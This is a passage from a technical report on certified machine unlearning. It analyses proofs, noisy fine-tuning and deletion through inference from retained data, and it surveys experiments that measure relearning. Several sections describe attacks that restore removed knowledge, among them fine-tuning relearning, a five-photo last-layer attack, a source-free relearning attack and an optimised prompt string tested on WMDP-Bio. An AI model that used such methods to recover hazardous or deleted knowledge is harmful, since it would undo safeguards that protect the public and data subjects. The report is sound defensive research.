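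Proposition 2 is meant to show that disagreement is inevitable. It treats inputs as points on a sphere in d dimensions and assumes that the two models agree on at most half of the surface. In high dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere lies very close to any region that covers at least half of it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. On a unit sphere with that many dimensions, at least 84 per cent of points lie within 0.03 of the region where the models disagree, and all but about one in seven million lie within 0.1.

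The geometry is correct, but the proposition assumes that the models disagree on half of all inputs. Hsu and colleagues write that this is easily satisfied when there are more than two classes, but they do not derive it from the certificate. Two classifiers that each get 93 per cent of test images right must agree on at least 86 per cent of them. This shows that the assumption needs evidence, though it doesn't refute it, because real images make up a tiny part of the sphere.

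The proof has further gaps. It multiplies the geometric result by 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), as if this were a lower bound on the chance of disagreement. Even if it were, its value at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would be about 0.003 per cent, far too small to make disagreement inevitable. The proof also assumes that any two different models disagree on a given input, although networks with different weights often give the same answer.

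Even with exact unlearning, two separate training runs can produce models that disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of retrained models recognise a certain blurred aeroplane. Two independently retrained models will then disagree about it in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of cases. If one of the two is labelled "unlearned", it will be right and the other wrong in half of these disagreements, a pattern Hsu and colleagues call residual knowledge.

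Their CIFAR-10 figure of over 7 per cent, for alterations of size 0.03, therefore needs the same count for two retrained models as a control. In their main comparison, they made 100 altered copies of each forgotten image and divided the share the unlearned model recognised by the share a retrained model recognised. They left the retrained model out of the plot because its ratio to itself is always 1.

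A second retrained model could have an average ratio above 1. Suppose one retrained model recognises 90 per cent of the copies of a first image and 60 per cent of those of a second, and another does the reverse. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08, although neither model was trained on the images. Averages slightly above 1 are therefore weak evidence of a trace. Larger differences from 1 are more informative, and some uncertified methods had ratios almost as high as the original model's.

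### Linear models on fixed features

Guo and colleagues proved their certificate for linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of an input's features. To delete an example, their method takes one Newton step to the estimated new minimum, using the gradient of the deleted example and the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. With a squared loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step lands exactly on the minimum and ε is zero without any noise.

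In logistic regression, the usual linear method for classification, the curvature of the loss varies, so the jump lands slightly off the minimum. A small gradient remains at the new weights, and its direction can reveal the deleted example. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the gradient's length is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With 100,001 examples and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1. To hide the remaining gradient, the developer adds a random linear term, scaled to this bound, to the loss before the original training.

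To use such methods on images, researchers usually keep a pretrained network fixed, use it to turn each image into a list of features, and certify only the layers on top. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), this certifies the whole model when the fixed part was trained on public data. That condition is essential because, if the forget set helped to train the fixed part, unlearning doesn't remove its influence there, and an adversary can fine-tune that part as well. A language model learns most of what it knows about a topic in pretraining, which produces the layers that this approach keeps fixed.

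Linear models also show the difference between the relative and the absolute standard. With the penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so an adversary who trains on the full dataset, including the forget set, will end up with the same weights from any starting point, certified or not.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues wanted a certificate that requires neither a convex nor a smooth loss. Their main method works as follows.

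1. Scale the trained weights down, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most C₀.
2. Draw a batch from the retain set, compute the gradient, and scale it down to a length of at most C₁ if it is longer.
3. Subtract η times this gradient from the weights, and also shrink the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the rate of shrinking.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
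5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T rounds are complete, then fine-tune on the retain set in the ordinary way.

After step 1, any two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Two gradients of length C₁ or less differ by at most 2C₁, however sharply the loss curves, so each update widens the gap by at most 2ηC₁. The gap grows by addition instead of compounding, and each round of noise hides part of it. If λ is zero, the variance that the proof requires is

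σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T)

The ordinary fine-tuning in step 5 is post-processing, so it does not weaken the certificate.

Koloskova and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 in all their unlearning runs and removed a random tenth of the training data. Their small networks had about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their method took 10 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 40 per cent accuracy and 23 epochs to reach 50 per cent, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30. On the harder CIFAR-100, they trained a small network on top of a fixed pretrained one, and their method reached 60 per cent in 32 epochs, compared with 34 epochs for retraining.

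In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy rounds, then overtook retraining after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still held useful information from its original training. The run's settings (η = 0.01, C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, λ = 50, σ = 0.25 and 30 noisy rounds) make that unlikely. Each round halves the weights, so the original ones shrink by a factor of about a billion. The gradients from all 30 rounds together add a vector of length at most 0.2, while the noise on 20,000 weights builds up to a length of about 41.

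A simpler baseline in the same experiments also suggests that at least part of the saving has another cause, possibly the scale of the starting weights. This baseline adds all the noise in one step. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation almost ten times C₀, the maximum length of the entire weight vector, so hardly anything of the original model can survive. Yet the baseline reached 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 25 epochs, still faster than retraining.

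The reference model, as in the definition of Sekhari and colleagues, is retrained without the forget set and then put through the same scaling, noise and fine-tuning. An experiment that compares relearning on the unlearned model and on a retrained model that skipped these steps would therefore mix the influence of the forget set with the effect of the noise.

### The block-wise version

Noise becomes more destructive as networks get larger, because its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* reports that a small vision transformer's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88 per cent to below 20 once unlearning by noisy fine-tuning began. Ordinary fine-tuning for 300 steps did not restore it.

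The paper's remedy is to divide the space of weights into 2, 4 or 10 orthogonal blocks. The developer runs noisy fine-tuning on one block while the others stay fixed, then moves on to the next. Each block receives a share of the total privacy budget. The noise on each active weight is no smaller, but with ten blocks each step disturbs only a tenth of the dimensions, so the network stays closer to a working state. In an experiment that removed one class of CIFAR-10 images, the resulting model recognised none of them and scored 83.4 per cent on the test images. Retraining scored 86.1 per cent but took 46 minutes, while the block method took less than one.

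A second change makes the certificate less secure. The proof of Koloskova and colleagues allows for any two starting models within 2C₀ of each other. The block-wise version replaces 2C₀ with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained weights. The experimenters trained ten pairs of models, one with a deletion and one without, using the same random choices for both, and chose a cautious value from the distances they observed. The certificate holds provided the true distance stays below this value.

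Ten pairs are too few to show that larger distances are rare enough. Even if all ten fall below the chosen value, larger distances could still occur in up to 26 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. A guarantee that does not assume the distance stays below that value would have to add the chance of a larger distance to δ, which the experiments set to only 0.00001. The paper does show how to recalculate the budget for a finished run if the estimate was too low.

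### Certificates that hold for any original model

The reason to accept an estimated distance is that a stronger guarantee conflicts with saving time. A certificate that covers any two starting models also covers a random, untrained one. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning of the trained model ends below 80 per cent accuracy in 5 per cent of runs. Proposition 3.2 of *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection* then implies that, at ε = 1, the same steps from a random network end below 80 per cent in at most about 14 per cent of runs. Those steps would therefore also be a way to train from scratch, so no method with this certificate can guarantee good accuracy and also be much faster than the best way of training from scratch.

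In an appendix to *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn proves a more general result, Proposition 5, for any unlearning method whose certificate holds for every training algorithm. The proof takes an ordinary training algorithm A and constructs a second one, B. If the data contain a certain marker example, B ignores everything else and returns a model with all weights set to zero. Otherwise, B does the same as A.

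Two deletions can leave the same data but start from different models. In the first, the dataset lacks the marker, so unlearning starts from the properly trained model. In the second, the dataset contains the marker and the request covers it too, so unlearning starts from the dummy. The certificate for B therefore requires both results to be close to the same reference model, and hence to each other. A method that produces nearly the same result from either model makes no real use of the trained one, and Gunn calls such methods "re-training in disguise".

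Applying the certificate twice limits how much the two results can differ. At ε = 1, they can differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the trained model could still help somewhat. At ε = 0.1, the factor is only about 1.22.

If unlearning would give nearly the same result from a dummy, the original model can give an adversary little head start in relearning. But the developer then has to do roughly as much computation as retraining would take, or accept a model with no accuracy guarantee. Methods that rely on facts about the original training can avoid this trade-off. Guo and colleagues start from the exact minimum of a convex loss, and the block-wise method relies on the estimated distance. Their certificates are valid only if those facts hold.

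### Certificates when the developer keeps training

A developer may also keep training a model after a deletion. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) study certificates for models that learn one task after another. For each new task, the developer minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared distance from the previous weights. People can ask the developer to remove any earlier task.

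The developer keeps an internal version of the model without noise and uses it as the starting point for the next task. The published version is a copy with Gaussian noise added, and only this copy has a certificate. The reference model is trained in the same way on the remaining tasks, and also has noise added.

In the simplest scheme, the developer leaves the internal model alone after a deletion request. Later tasks gradually overwrite the deleted one, and the noise on each published copy hides whatever difference remains. If the loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, each new task multiplies the gap between the internal model and its retrained counterpart by at most

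ρ = λ/(μ + λ)

For λ = 1 and μ = 0.1, ρ is about 0.91, and at most 15 per cent of the gap is left after 20 tasks. For μ = −0.1, which allows some downward curvature, ρ is about 1.11, and the gap can grow eightfold over 20 tasks, so the noise has to grow with it. As with fine-tuning, these are upper bounds, and the actual gap may be smaller.

In this setting, whether the certificate still holds after further training depends on who does the training. An adversary who fine-tunes the published copy is post-processing a certified model, so the certificate still holds. The developer, however, trains the internal model on the next task, and that model is not certified, so the next published copy needs a new calculation and fresh noise. Hu and colleagues certify each release separately. An adversary who collects several releases has several noisy views of one internal model, which is the kind of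 hidden state that Chourasia and Shah warned about.

The developer could instead continue training from the noisy published model and delete the internal one. The post-processing theorem would then cover all later training on data that do not depend on the deleted task. However, every new task would start from a less accurate model.

### Measured relearning times

Most experiments on certified methods measure something other than relearning. Koloskova and colleagues track how fast accuracy recovers when they fine-tune on the retained data, and the block-wise paper tests membership inference. Hsu and colleagues, however, report relearning times for several methods of the certified kind. They removed 2,000 aeroplane photographs, half of those in the training data, from a CIFAR-10 classifier, then fine-tuned each model until its loss on these photographs was within 5 per cent of the original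 model's. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Model | Epochs to relearn | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 17.3 ± 6.7 | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set without noise | 0.2 ± 0.04 | 94.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set with noise | 20.7 ± 14.6 | 90.7% |

Without noise, the model relearned the photographs almost immediately, but with noise it took about as long as the retrained model, as the theory suggests it should, since the certificate depends on the noise. But part of the delay may come from damage to the model, because the noisy model was also less accurate on the test images.

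The comparison is too imprecise to check a certificate. Hsu and colleagues do not state an ε for the noisy run. If ε were 1, the certificate would allow an average between about 6 and 47 epochs for a reference average of 17.3. The standard deviation over three runs is 14.6. The control was also a model retrained without the noise that many of these certificates include in the reference.

In a smaller setting with 100 forgotten images, the retrained model needed 3.3 epochs to relearn them. A method that adds noise according to how much each weight matters for the retained data needed 3.0, and one that approximates the network by a linear model needed 4.7. The experiment gives no relearning time for the method of Guo and colleagues.

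RURK, the method Hsu and colleagues propose, penalises the model for recognising altered versions of the forgotten images. On the full CIFAR-10 task, the model had still not relearned these images after 30 epochs. They ran RURK without noise, so this version has no certificate. They note that protecting against larger alterations would increase ε in a version with noise, which fits the conflict described earlier between extra resistance and a small ε.

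## Experiments on what models infer from the data that were kept

Removing data from a model does not always remove the knowledge those data contained. A certificate compares the certified model with a reference model, and the retain set influences both. If the retain set supports a fact, the reference model may output that fact, and the certified model will then output it about as often.

### A deleted sentence that two others imply

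Suppose the training data contain three sentences about a family: B is A's parent, C is B's parent, and C is A's grandparent. The developer deletes the sentence about the grandparent and retrains from scratch. Asked who A's grandparent is, the retrained model may combine the two remaining sentences and answer C. If it does so in 90 per cent of runs, an exactly unlearned model does too, and by the limits given earlier, a certified model with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ does so in at least 88.9 per cent. A procedure whose models never named C would therefore violate the certified guarantee.

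If the deleted sentence were also the only source for C's birthday, though, the retrained model could only guess the date. Deleting data therefore removes a piece of knowledge only if nothing in the retain set supports it. The definition of certified unlearning has no term for a fact or a skill, so it is the same in both cases.

### Observed and latent information

Bogen and colleagues describe this gap as a difference between observed and latent information. Observed information consists of examples that a developer can find in the dataset and remove before training. Latent information consists of patterns that a model learns across many examples, such as what Spiderman looks like. Retraining can exclude the examples, but nobody can guarantee how it affects the patterns. Bogen and colleagues therefore avoid the term "exact unlearning", which readers could take to mean that a method can exactly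 remove anything.

Their examples vary in strength. A model may produce a particular phone number even after the developer has deleted every document that contains it, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers. But a model that can write any seven-digit number will sometimes write the deleted one by chance, without any link to its owner. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, still draws something very like Mickey Mouse. However, its training data include personal photographs that show the character, so selecting pictures by licence did not exclude direct evidence of what he looks like. An example about health is closer to true inference. A company deletes one person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then gives the model the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health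 from what it learned about the others.

A user can also put knowledge back through the prompt, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning*. Large language models can often carry out a task from a description alone, which researchers call in-context learning. In the paper's toy model, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a zebra is big and striped and gallops, and a tiger is a big, striped cat. If the developer removes the concept of a tiger by exact unlearning, all six features remain because they also define cats and zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat and ask questions about it.

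Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples and report no measurements. Their point matters less when the user has to supply more of the knowledge, since someone who can define a tiger already knows what one is. The more worrying case, which Bogen and colleagues also raise, is a user who has instructions from elsewhere and needs a model to explain the difficult parts or fill in a missing step. A later section reports how well language models use hazardous text in the prompt when developers had filtered the topic out of their pretraining data.

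### Inference from scattered evidence

The inference in the family example needs only two sentences. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact from thousands of documents when no single document is enough. They wanted to know whether developers could keep a model from learning a dangerous fact by censoring every statement of it.

Researchers gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 on statements about where each coded city lay in relation to known ones. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised. Each model saw about 5,000 statements per coded city. It then had to answer questions without writing out any reasoning or seeing the statements again.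 Averaged over ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time. In multiple-choice questions about the local food, with wrong answers taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent.

In another task, models had to pool evidence from many coin flips to infer whether a coin landed heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8. Telling the two apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on single flips were often wrong about the exact bias, but those trained on the 0.8 coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than the others did. The experimenters could use this difference to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

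The fine-tuning data never stated that City 50337 is Paris. These models therefore correspond to a model retrained after that statement was deleted, and exact unlearning would leave the inference intact. The conditions favoured the inference, because thousands of uniform documents all supported the same hidden fact, whereas in pretraining such evidence would be scattered among a mass of unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. But developers have long since surpassed those models, and the judgement applied only to answers without written reasoning.

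Later work found the same kind of inference in other settings, but not reliably. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learned descriptions of invented chatbots and then had to work out which chatbot had produced some sample answers. GPT-4o could do this for some behaviours, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it. Models can also pick up traits that no training example describes. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned to choose the risky option could report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it behave in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

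### Facts that follow from other facts

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) turned the grandparent problem into a benchmark. The benchmark contains 400 facts about the family relationships of 100 invented people, 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules of deduction, such as "if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child." Under the paper's definition, a model has deeply unlearned a fact only if that fact no longer follows, by these rules, from the facts the model retains.

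Wu, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on these facts, then used four approximate methods to unlearn 55 of them, one at a time. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target answer less likely, could remove the target alone with little other loss. Blocking the deductions that lead to the target caused far more loss. For each target, they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to derive. When a method had removed at least 80 per cent of such a set, the best average accuracy on all other facts was 77 per cent for Llama2-7B and 74 per cent for Llama3-8B. Even removing 80 per cent may not be enough, because one remaining fact can still allow the target to be deduced.

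The benchmark assumes that the adversary extracts the remaining facts and does the deduction outside the model. It therefore measures whether the model still contains the information needed for the deduction, so a model that fails the test may never draw the conclusion itself.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested the unlearning of 200 real facts each in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The facts came from a collection based largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts and gave those it still affirmed to another language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the deleted fact. In most cases, unlearning was at least 20 per cent less effective by this measure than when measured by direct questions about the deleted fact.

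In one case, unlearning left a model unsure whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the deleted fact from these two statements. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because an architect who works for a company may not have designed every building it owns.

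These results show that direct questions are a poor test of whether the knowledge is gone. They do not show that approximate unlearning does worse than exact unlearning, because neither experiment included a retrained model, and retraining without the target facts would also leave the supporting facts in place.

### Immediate answers, prompted answers and fast learning

A model's inferences from the retain set can help an adversary in three ways. These three ways affect the absolute standard differently, but a certified model with a small ε meets the relative standard in every case.

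A retrained model may already have the capability, like the family model that names C when asked. Retrained image classifiers likewise recognise many typical images of the kind the developer deleted. Such a model fails the absolute standard before the adversary does any training.

In other cases, a retrained model fails on the direct question but succeeds with help. It may not name A's grandparent, C, when asked directly, but a user can find the name by asking for A's parent and then for that person's parent. A model that writes out its reasoning can work through the same two questions by itself. If the absolute standard counts only training steps, it does not measure recovery through prompting. A developer who worries about misuse should also test the model with prompts, including some that supply related information.

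The prompts in such tests can themselves contain the answers they are meant to draw out. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues examine an attack that optimises a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and puts it in front of every test question. They estimate that the string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed for the answers to 55 per cent of WMDP-Bio, which has just under 1,300 questions with four options each. To test whether a string could carry answers in this way, they trained a small Llama model on the test until it overfitted, then optimised a string on that copy. With the string in front of each question, the original model's score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The experiment does not show whether the string carried some of the answers or drew out biology that the model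 had learned in pretraining.

Finally, a retrained model may lack the knowledge but need only a few examples to learn it. Suppose the developer deletes both the grandparent sentence and the sentence stating that C is B's parent. The retrained model can no longer work out who the grandparent is, but it can if an adversary teaches it only that C is B's parent. The absolute standard concerns how many examples the model needs. *Out-of-Context Abduction* gives some evidence that background knowledge reduces this number, since models that had learned a chatbot's description became easier to train on examples of its behaviour.

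Fast learning can also mislead anyone who checks the relative standard without a control. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, a standard unlearning dataset about invented authors. This significantly raised its accuracy on questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it cannot have been recovering old knowledge. It had probably learned regularities that the questions share. An experimenter who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might conclude that the deleted facts were still in its weights. Measuring how much of the rise is new learning requires a control model that never had those facts.

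### Widening the forget set

One reply is that the developer can also delete everything that implies the fact, which in the family example is only one more sentence. The certificate would then refer to a model that never trained on the supporting data either.

Realistic forget sets grow much faster. In the benchmark of Wu, Yadav and colleagues, blocking the deduction of a single family fact can require removing more than ten of the 700 facts. If each deletion has ε = 0.1, eleven deletions add up to ε = 1.1. Evidence scattered across many statements is even harder to remove. Three exact distances to known places are generally enough to locate a point on the globe, so a developer could delete 5,000 of the roughly 5,045 statements about City 50337 and still leave enough information to identify Paris. Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few statements GPT-3.5 needed, but a widened forget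 set would have to contain nearly all the statements, although each one is a harmless piece of geography.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested the reply on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, which implies the same fact. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains of this kind, so these were hard cases. An automated search found 2,618 valid chains in Qwen and 1,376 in Gemma, or about 26 and 14 per target. It found none for 4 per cent of the targets in Qwen and 7 per cent in Gemma, although every target had at least one.

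They then compared three forget sets. The narrowest held only the targets, and the widest added every supporting fact the search had found. The third added a minimum cut, which is the lowest-weight set of facts whose removal breaks every known chain. The table gives results for a method that makes the deleted answers less likely while continuing to train on other data. The forgetting score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much unlearning weakened the supporting chains. The other columns show what share of answers about nearby but irrelevant facts stayed the same.

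| Forget set | Forgetting, Qwen | Nearby answers kept, Qwen | Forgetting, Gemma | Nearby answers kept, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 94.8% | 0.39 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61.3% | 1.00 | 19.6% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89.1% | 0.58 | 84.4% |

With the widest forget set, two simpler methods gave Gemma a perfect forgetting score, but the model then scored zero on nearby answers and on a general reasoning test. The perfect score reflects this damage, because a model that gets everything wrong also breaks every chain. The minimum cut avoided most of this harm, but it worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score over five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more chains for the additional targets.

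Some of these losses come from the approximate methods. A model retrained without the supporting facts would lack those facts but should still be able to reason. Retraining causes a different loss, because the developer deletes documents rather than isolated facts. To remove the fact that Arthur is Ron's father, the developer would have to find every passage that states or implies it, and would lose everything else in those passages. None of these experiments measured that loss.

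Someone also has to choose which facts to delete. The developer in the family example could delete either of the two parent sentences, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. For more than half of the facts in their benchmark, Wu, Yadav and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete. Wang and colleagues prefer to delete facts about which the model is less confident. This rule is convenient, but a fact that the model barely knows may be the one that users most need.

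For real deletion requests, the boundary is even less clear. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a person's request to delete their pictures should cover family photographs, or pictures in which they appear only in the background. A developer could stop a model from drawing Spiderman by removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but this would remove far more than intended. Similarly, a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few developers would remove school chemistry to prevent that. The choice of what to remove depends on how much harm the developer expects and how much users need the related knowledge, and someone must make that choice before anyone can begin to prove unlearning.

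Even a well-chosen forget set blocks only what the model could infer without new data. The supporting facts are usually harmless by themselves, so an adversary can often find them elsewhere and train the model on them. The amount of training the model then needs depends on everything else in the retain set.

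## Experiments with image classifiers retrained without chosen images

To find out how much training a retrained model needs to relearn the removed data, experimenters have to build one and attack it. For a large language model, this would mean repeating all of pretraining. A small image classifier trains in a few hours, so experimenters can run the same attack on both the retrained and unlearned models. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, chose classifiers partly for this reason. They also wanted a forget set with an exact boundary, and nobody can list every document from which a language model learns about bioweapons. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so its score doesn't depend on the wording of a question, as a language model's can. Classifiers also avoid the inferences from retained data described in the previous section.

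### Forgetting unusual photographs

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. They then removed 500 of the aeroplanes. If the 500 are typical, a model retrained without them still recognises practically all of them, because it has learned from the other 4,500. The same happens if the 500 are chosen at random, since most photographs are typical. In both cases there is almost nothing to relearn, and the unlearned models behave much like the retrained one.

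The experimenters therefore focused on atypical photographs. They used published consistency scores, which estimate how reliably models classify a photograph they did not train on, and removed the 500 aeroplane photographs with the lowest scores from the training data. The retrained model recognised slightly less than half of them.

In the attack, they fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs. They measured accuracy only on forgotten photographs left out of the fine-tuning. The retrained model's accuracy hardly changed when they added no forgotten photographs, and rose slightly when they added 10 or 100.

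Three of the unlearning methods tested were random relabelling, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set; SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original model; and circuit breakers, which does the same to its internal features. All three lowered accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes to around 50 per cent, close to the retrained model's. Fine-tuning on the retained photographs alone then raised that accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. The same fine-tuning did not improve the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes, so the unlearned models must still have held information about them. The unlearned models therefore failed the relative standard, which is also Siddiqui and colleagues' criterion.

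The contrast was just as sharp when the 500 atypical photographs came from all ten classes. The retrained model gained nothing even from 100 forgotten examples, presumably because learning to classify an atypical frog helps little with an atypical lorry. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried TAR, a method designed to protect language models against fine-tuning, but it added no resistance here.

The adversary in these tests has the whole retain set, which real adversaries often lack. When the experimenters instead fine-tuned a SCRUB model on new photographs of the same ten classes, its performance on the forgotten photographs recovered less, especially when few or no forgotten photographs were included. Photographs from the original training seem particularly effective at restoring that performance.

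Whether the retrained model meets the absolute standard depends on how many of the 500 photographs the adversary has. The model resisted an adversary with up to 100 of them, but an adversary with all 500 can train on them. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues described earlier, a retrained model learned 2,000 forgotten aeroplane images in about 17 epochs.

### Distance from the original weights

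Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each unlearned model's weights were from the original model's. The distance was small for SCRUB, circuit breakers and random relabelling, all of which failed to resist relearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set with a penalty on large weights moved the weights further and gave more resistance.

They also blended the weights of two models in varying proportions and tested the results. A loss barrier separated the original and retrained models, meaning that blends of the two performed badly, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the original model and the SCRUB model, which may be why ordinary training on retained photographs could lead the SCRUB model back to the original so easily.

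Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance. The simplest adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Over 11 million weights, this noise has a length of about 66. The method resembles the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, but it has no certificate because it omits the limits on weights and gradients that their proof needs. A second method trains the model to move away from its original weights. Both methods resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones, but the most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy. The second method lost its resistance on ResNet-34, a network almost twice as large, when the experimenters reused the settings from the smaller network. A third method creates a loss barrier without moving the weights very far, and it gave less protection on CIFAR-10,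 so distance predicted resistance better than the barrier did.

Even a large distance from the original model does not guarantee resistance to relearning. The growth bound discussed earlier concerned distance from the retrained model instead. Suppose a developer reorders the units in every hidden layer of the original network and keeps all their connections. The weights are now far from their original values, and blending the two versions will usually give poor models, but the reordered network computes the same outputs and relearns at the same speed as the original.

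### Restoring a class from five photographs

The retrained models in those experiments were trained on thousands of other aeroplane images. Removing every aeroplane from the training data is closer to removing a topic from a language model. A classifier retrained without the class never predicts "aeroplane", so its accuracy on aeroplanes starts at zero.

In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) attack such models through the last layer. A classifier's earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of features. The last layer holds one vector of weights for each class and picks the class whose vector best matches those features. The attack changes only the missing class's vector, replacing it with the average features of five photographs from that class or with a blend of that average and the old vector. They chose the blend so that accuracy on the retained classes fell by no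 more than one percentage point.

With five photographs, the retrained model's accuracy on the missing CIFAR-10 class rose from 0 to 58.7 per cent. When ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 were missing, it reached 44.6 per cent. In a face recognition test, Ha and colleagues removed 500 people from the training data. Given five photographs of each person, the retrained model recognised 78.9 per cent of their pictures. If a company had honoured these people's deletion requests by retraining from scratch, its system could still identify most of them once someone supplied a few photographs.

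The attack can't have recovered erased information from the retrained model, which never had that information, although Ha and colleagues describe the attack this way in the plain-language summary of *Unlearning's Blind Spots*. The model had learned to tell other faces apart, and the five photographs supplied the information it lacked.

On CIFAR-10, some unlearned models recovered more than the retrained one. The attack restored accuracy to 95.3 per cent after SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, and to 83.8 per cent after DELETE, which trains the model to spread its probability over the retained classes. But the gap depends heavily on the blend. When the new vector made up 60 per cent of it, the retrained model scored 2.2 per cent and SalUn scored 76.2. On faces, the order reversed for DELETE, which scored 25.5 per cent, far below the retrained model,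 though its accuracy on the retained people had fallen to 86.8 per cent, against 98.9 for the retrained model.

Ha and colleagues' method, Spotter, scatters the features of the forgotten class so that an average of five represents none of them well. It held the attack to 0.24 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 per cent on faces. Accuracy on test photographs of the retained CIFAR-10 classes was 94.0 per cent, compared with 94.7 after retraining. Ha and colleagues argue that when the aim is safety, unlearning should be judged by whether anyone can quickly restore the class, which this report calls the absolute standard, rather than by comparison with the retrained model.

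Spotter illustrates the conflict between extra resistance and a small ε. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier limits on the chance of success also apply to average accuracy. The retrained model's average accuracy of 58.7 per cent is about 245 times Spotter's 0.24 per cent. If these averages over three runs are close to the true ones, any certificate comparing Spotter with ordinary retraining needs an ε of at least about 5.5. Trust in Spotter therefore has to rest on tests. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee and that they did not consider adversaries who adapt to the defence. Such an adversary could, for example, retrain the layers that compute the features, which this attack leaves unchanged.

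### Restoring a class from no photographs

The attack in Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), *Source-Free Class Relearning*, doesn't use even the five photographs. It generates random lists of features and classifies them with the model's last layer. It keeps the lists classified with the most confidence as examples of the retained classes, relabels those classified with the least confidence as the missing class, and trains the last layer on both.

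The model retrained without one class recognised an average of 32.7 per cent of that class's test photographs on CIFAR-10 and 46.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. The attack also lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes from 80.2 to 72.6 per cent.

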